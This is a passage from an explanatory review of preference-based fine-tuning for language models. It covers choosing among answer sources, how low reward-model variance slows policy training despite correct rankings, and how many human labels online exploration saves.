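The practical method doesn't depend on this bound. It estimates how often each source of answers beats the current policy and favours the source that wins most often. When no other source is better, the learner goes back to its own answers. This resembles adding an expert's clips to the comparisons in Atari, except that here the learner has to find out which expert is worth copying.

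Huang and colleagues tested the method on news summaries with T5-small, which has only 80 million parameters. They used a reward model based on Llama 3 8B in place of a human judge. The sources included two automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary and two larger T5 models. After three iterations, the policy beat one trained by ordinary iterative DPO in 54.0% (±1.2 points) of comparisons. It won 50.6% against a policy that had used only the best source. The method therefore found a useful source that had not been specified in advance, but the improvement was modest.

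### Correct rankings with almost equal scores

Even with better coverage, the policy may fail to learn from the reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can stall even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. This can happen when *reward variance* is low, meaning that the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

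Suppose a policy can adjust the log-probability weight of each answer separately. Ignoring the penalty, the slope for answer $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If three equally likely answers score 0, 0.5 and 1, the slope for the best answer is 0.17. If they score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the ranking is the same but the slope is only 0.0033. Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example. It wouldn't work as well if the reward model also gave extreme scores to answers that the policy almost never writes, because those scores would grow too.

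Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. The variance in the second example is 2,500 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 14 times longer. The theorem assumes exact slopes and very small updates, and it applies to both the true reward and the score used for training.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the preferences and served as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also compressed the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models, adjusted to a common scale.

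| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate reward models. In the first few passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the model's mistakes mattered more, and the true reward levelled off sooner or could fall.

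Variance is therefore useful only if the reward model is also reasonably accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one produced the largest gain in that reward model's own score but not the best answers. The best reward model also depended on the starting language model, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's typical answers but similar scores to another's.

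This kind of stall differs from the loop's local optimum because the reward model already ranks the better answers higher. If the policy sometimes writes those answers, we could sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. If this worked but training didn't, that would suggest that low variance is the problem. New comparisons of the policy's own answers might still help, since reward models trained on those answers had twice the variance of models trained on the dataset.

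### How many labels does exploration save?

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in labels. Gemma language models trained at Google DeepMind with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The program updates the language model and the reward model as the judge's choices arrive. The reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and the program uses this estimate to look for informative comparisons. The program also adds a small positive amount to each of the language model's training signals.

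The tenfold saving includes the benefit of online training as well as exploration, because the offline RLHF baseline can't collect fresh answers. Extrapolating from their results, Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold, with a million online labels matching a billion offline ones. For that to happen, the number of offline labels needed to match online training must grow roughly as the 2.2 power of the number of online labels, up to 50 times as many online labels as in the reported comparison.

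The reduction in labels can be much smaller when the comparison is with a learner that already collects fresh answers. SE-POPO's win rate on new prompts was 68.2% after two iterations and 73.3% after three, while iterative DPO reached 72.4% after three. If every iteration used the same number of labels and the win rate rose steadily between iterations, SE-POPO would have matched iterative DPO with about 6% fewer labels. Cercola and colleagues' results with a small language model suggested a larger benefit from Bayesian query selection, but they came from few runs and the baseline was unstable.

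The difference would matter a great deal if people supplied the labels. At one minute per comparison, using 20,000 labels instead of 200,000 would save 3,000 hours. Cutting 20,000 labels by 6% would save 20 hours.
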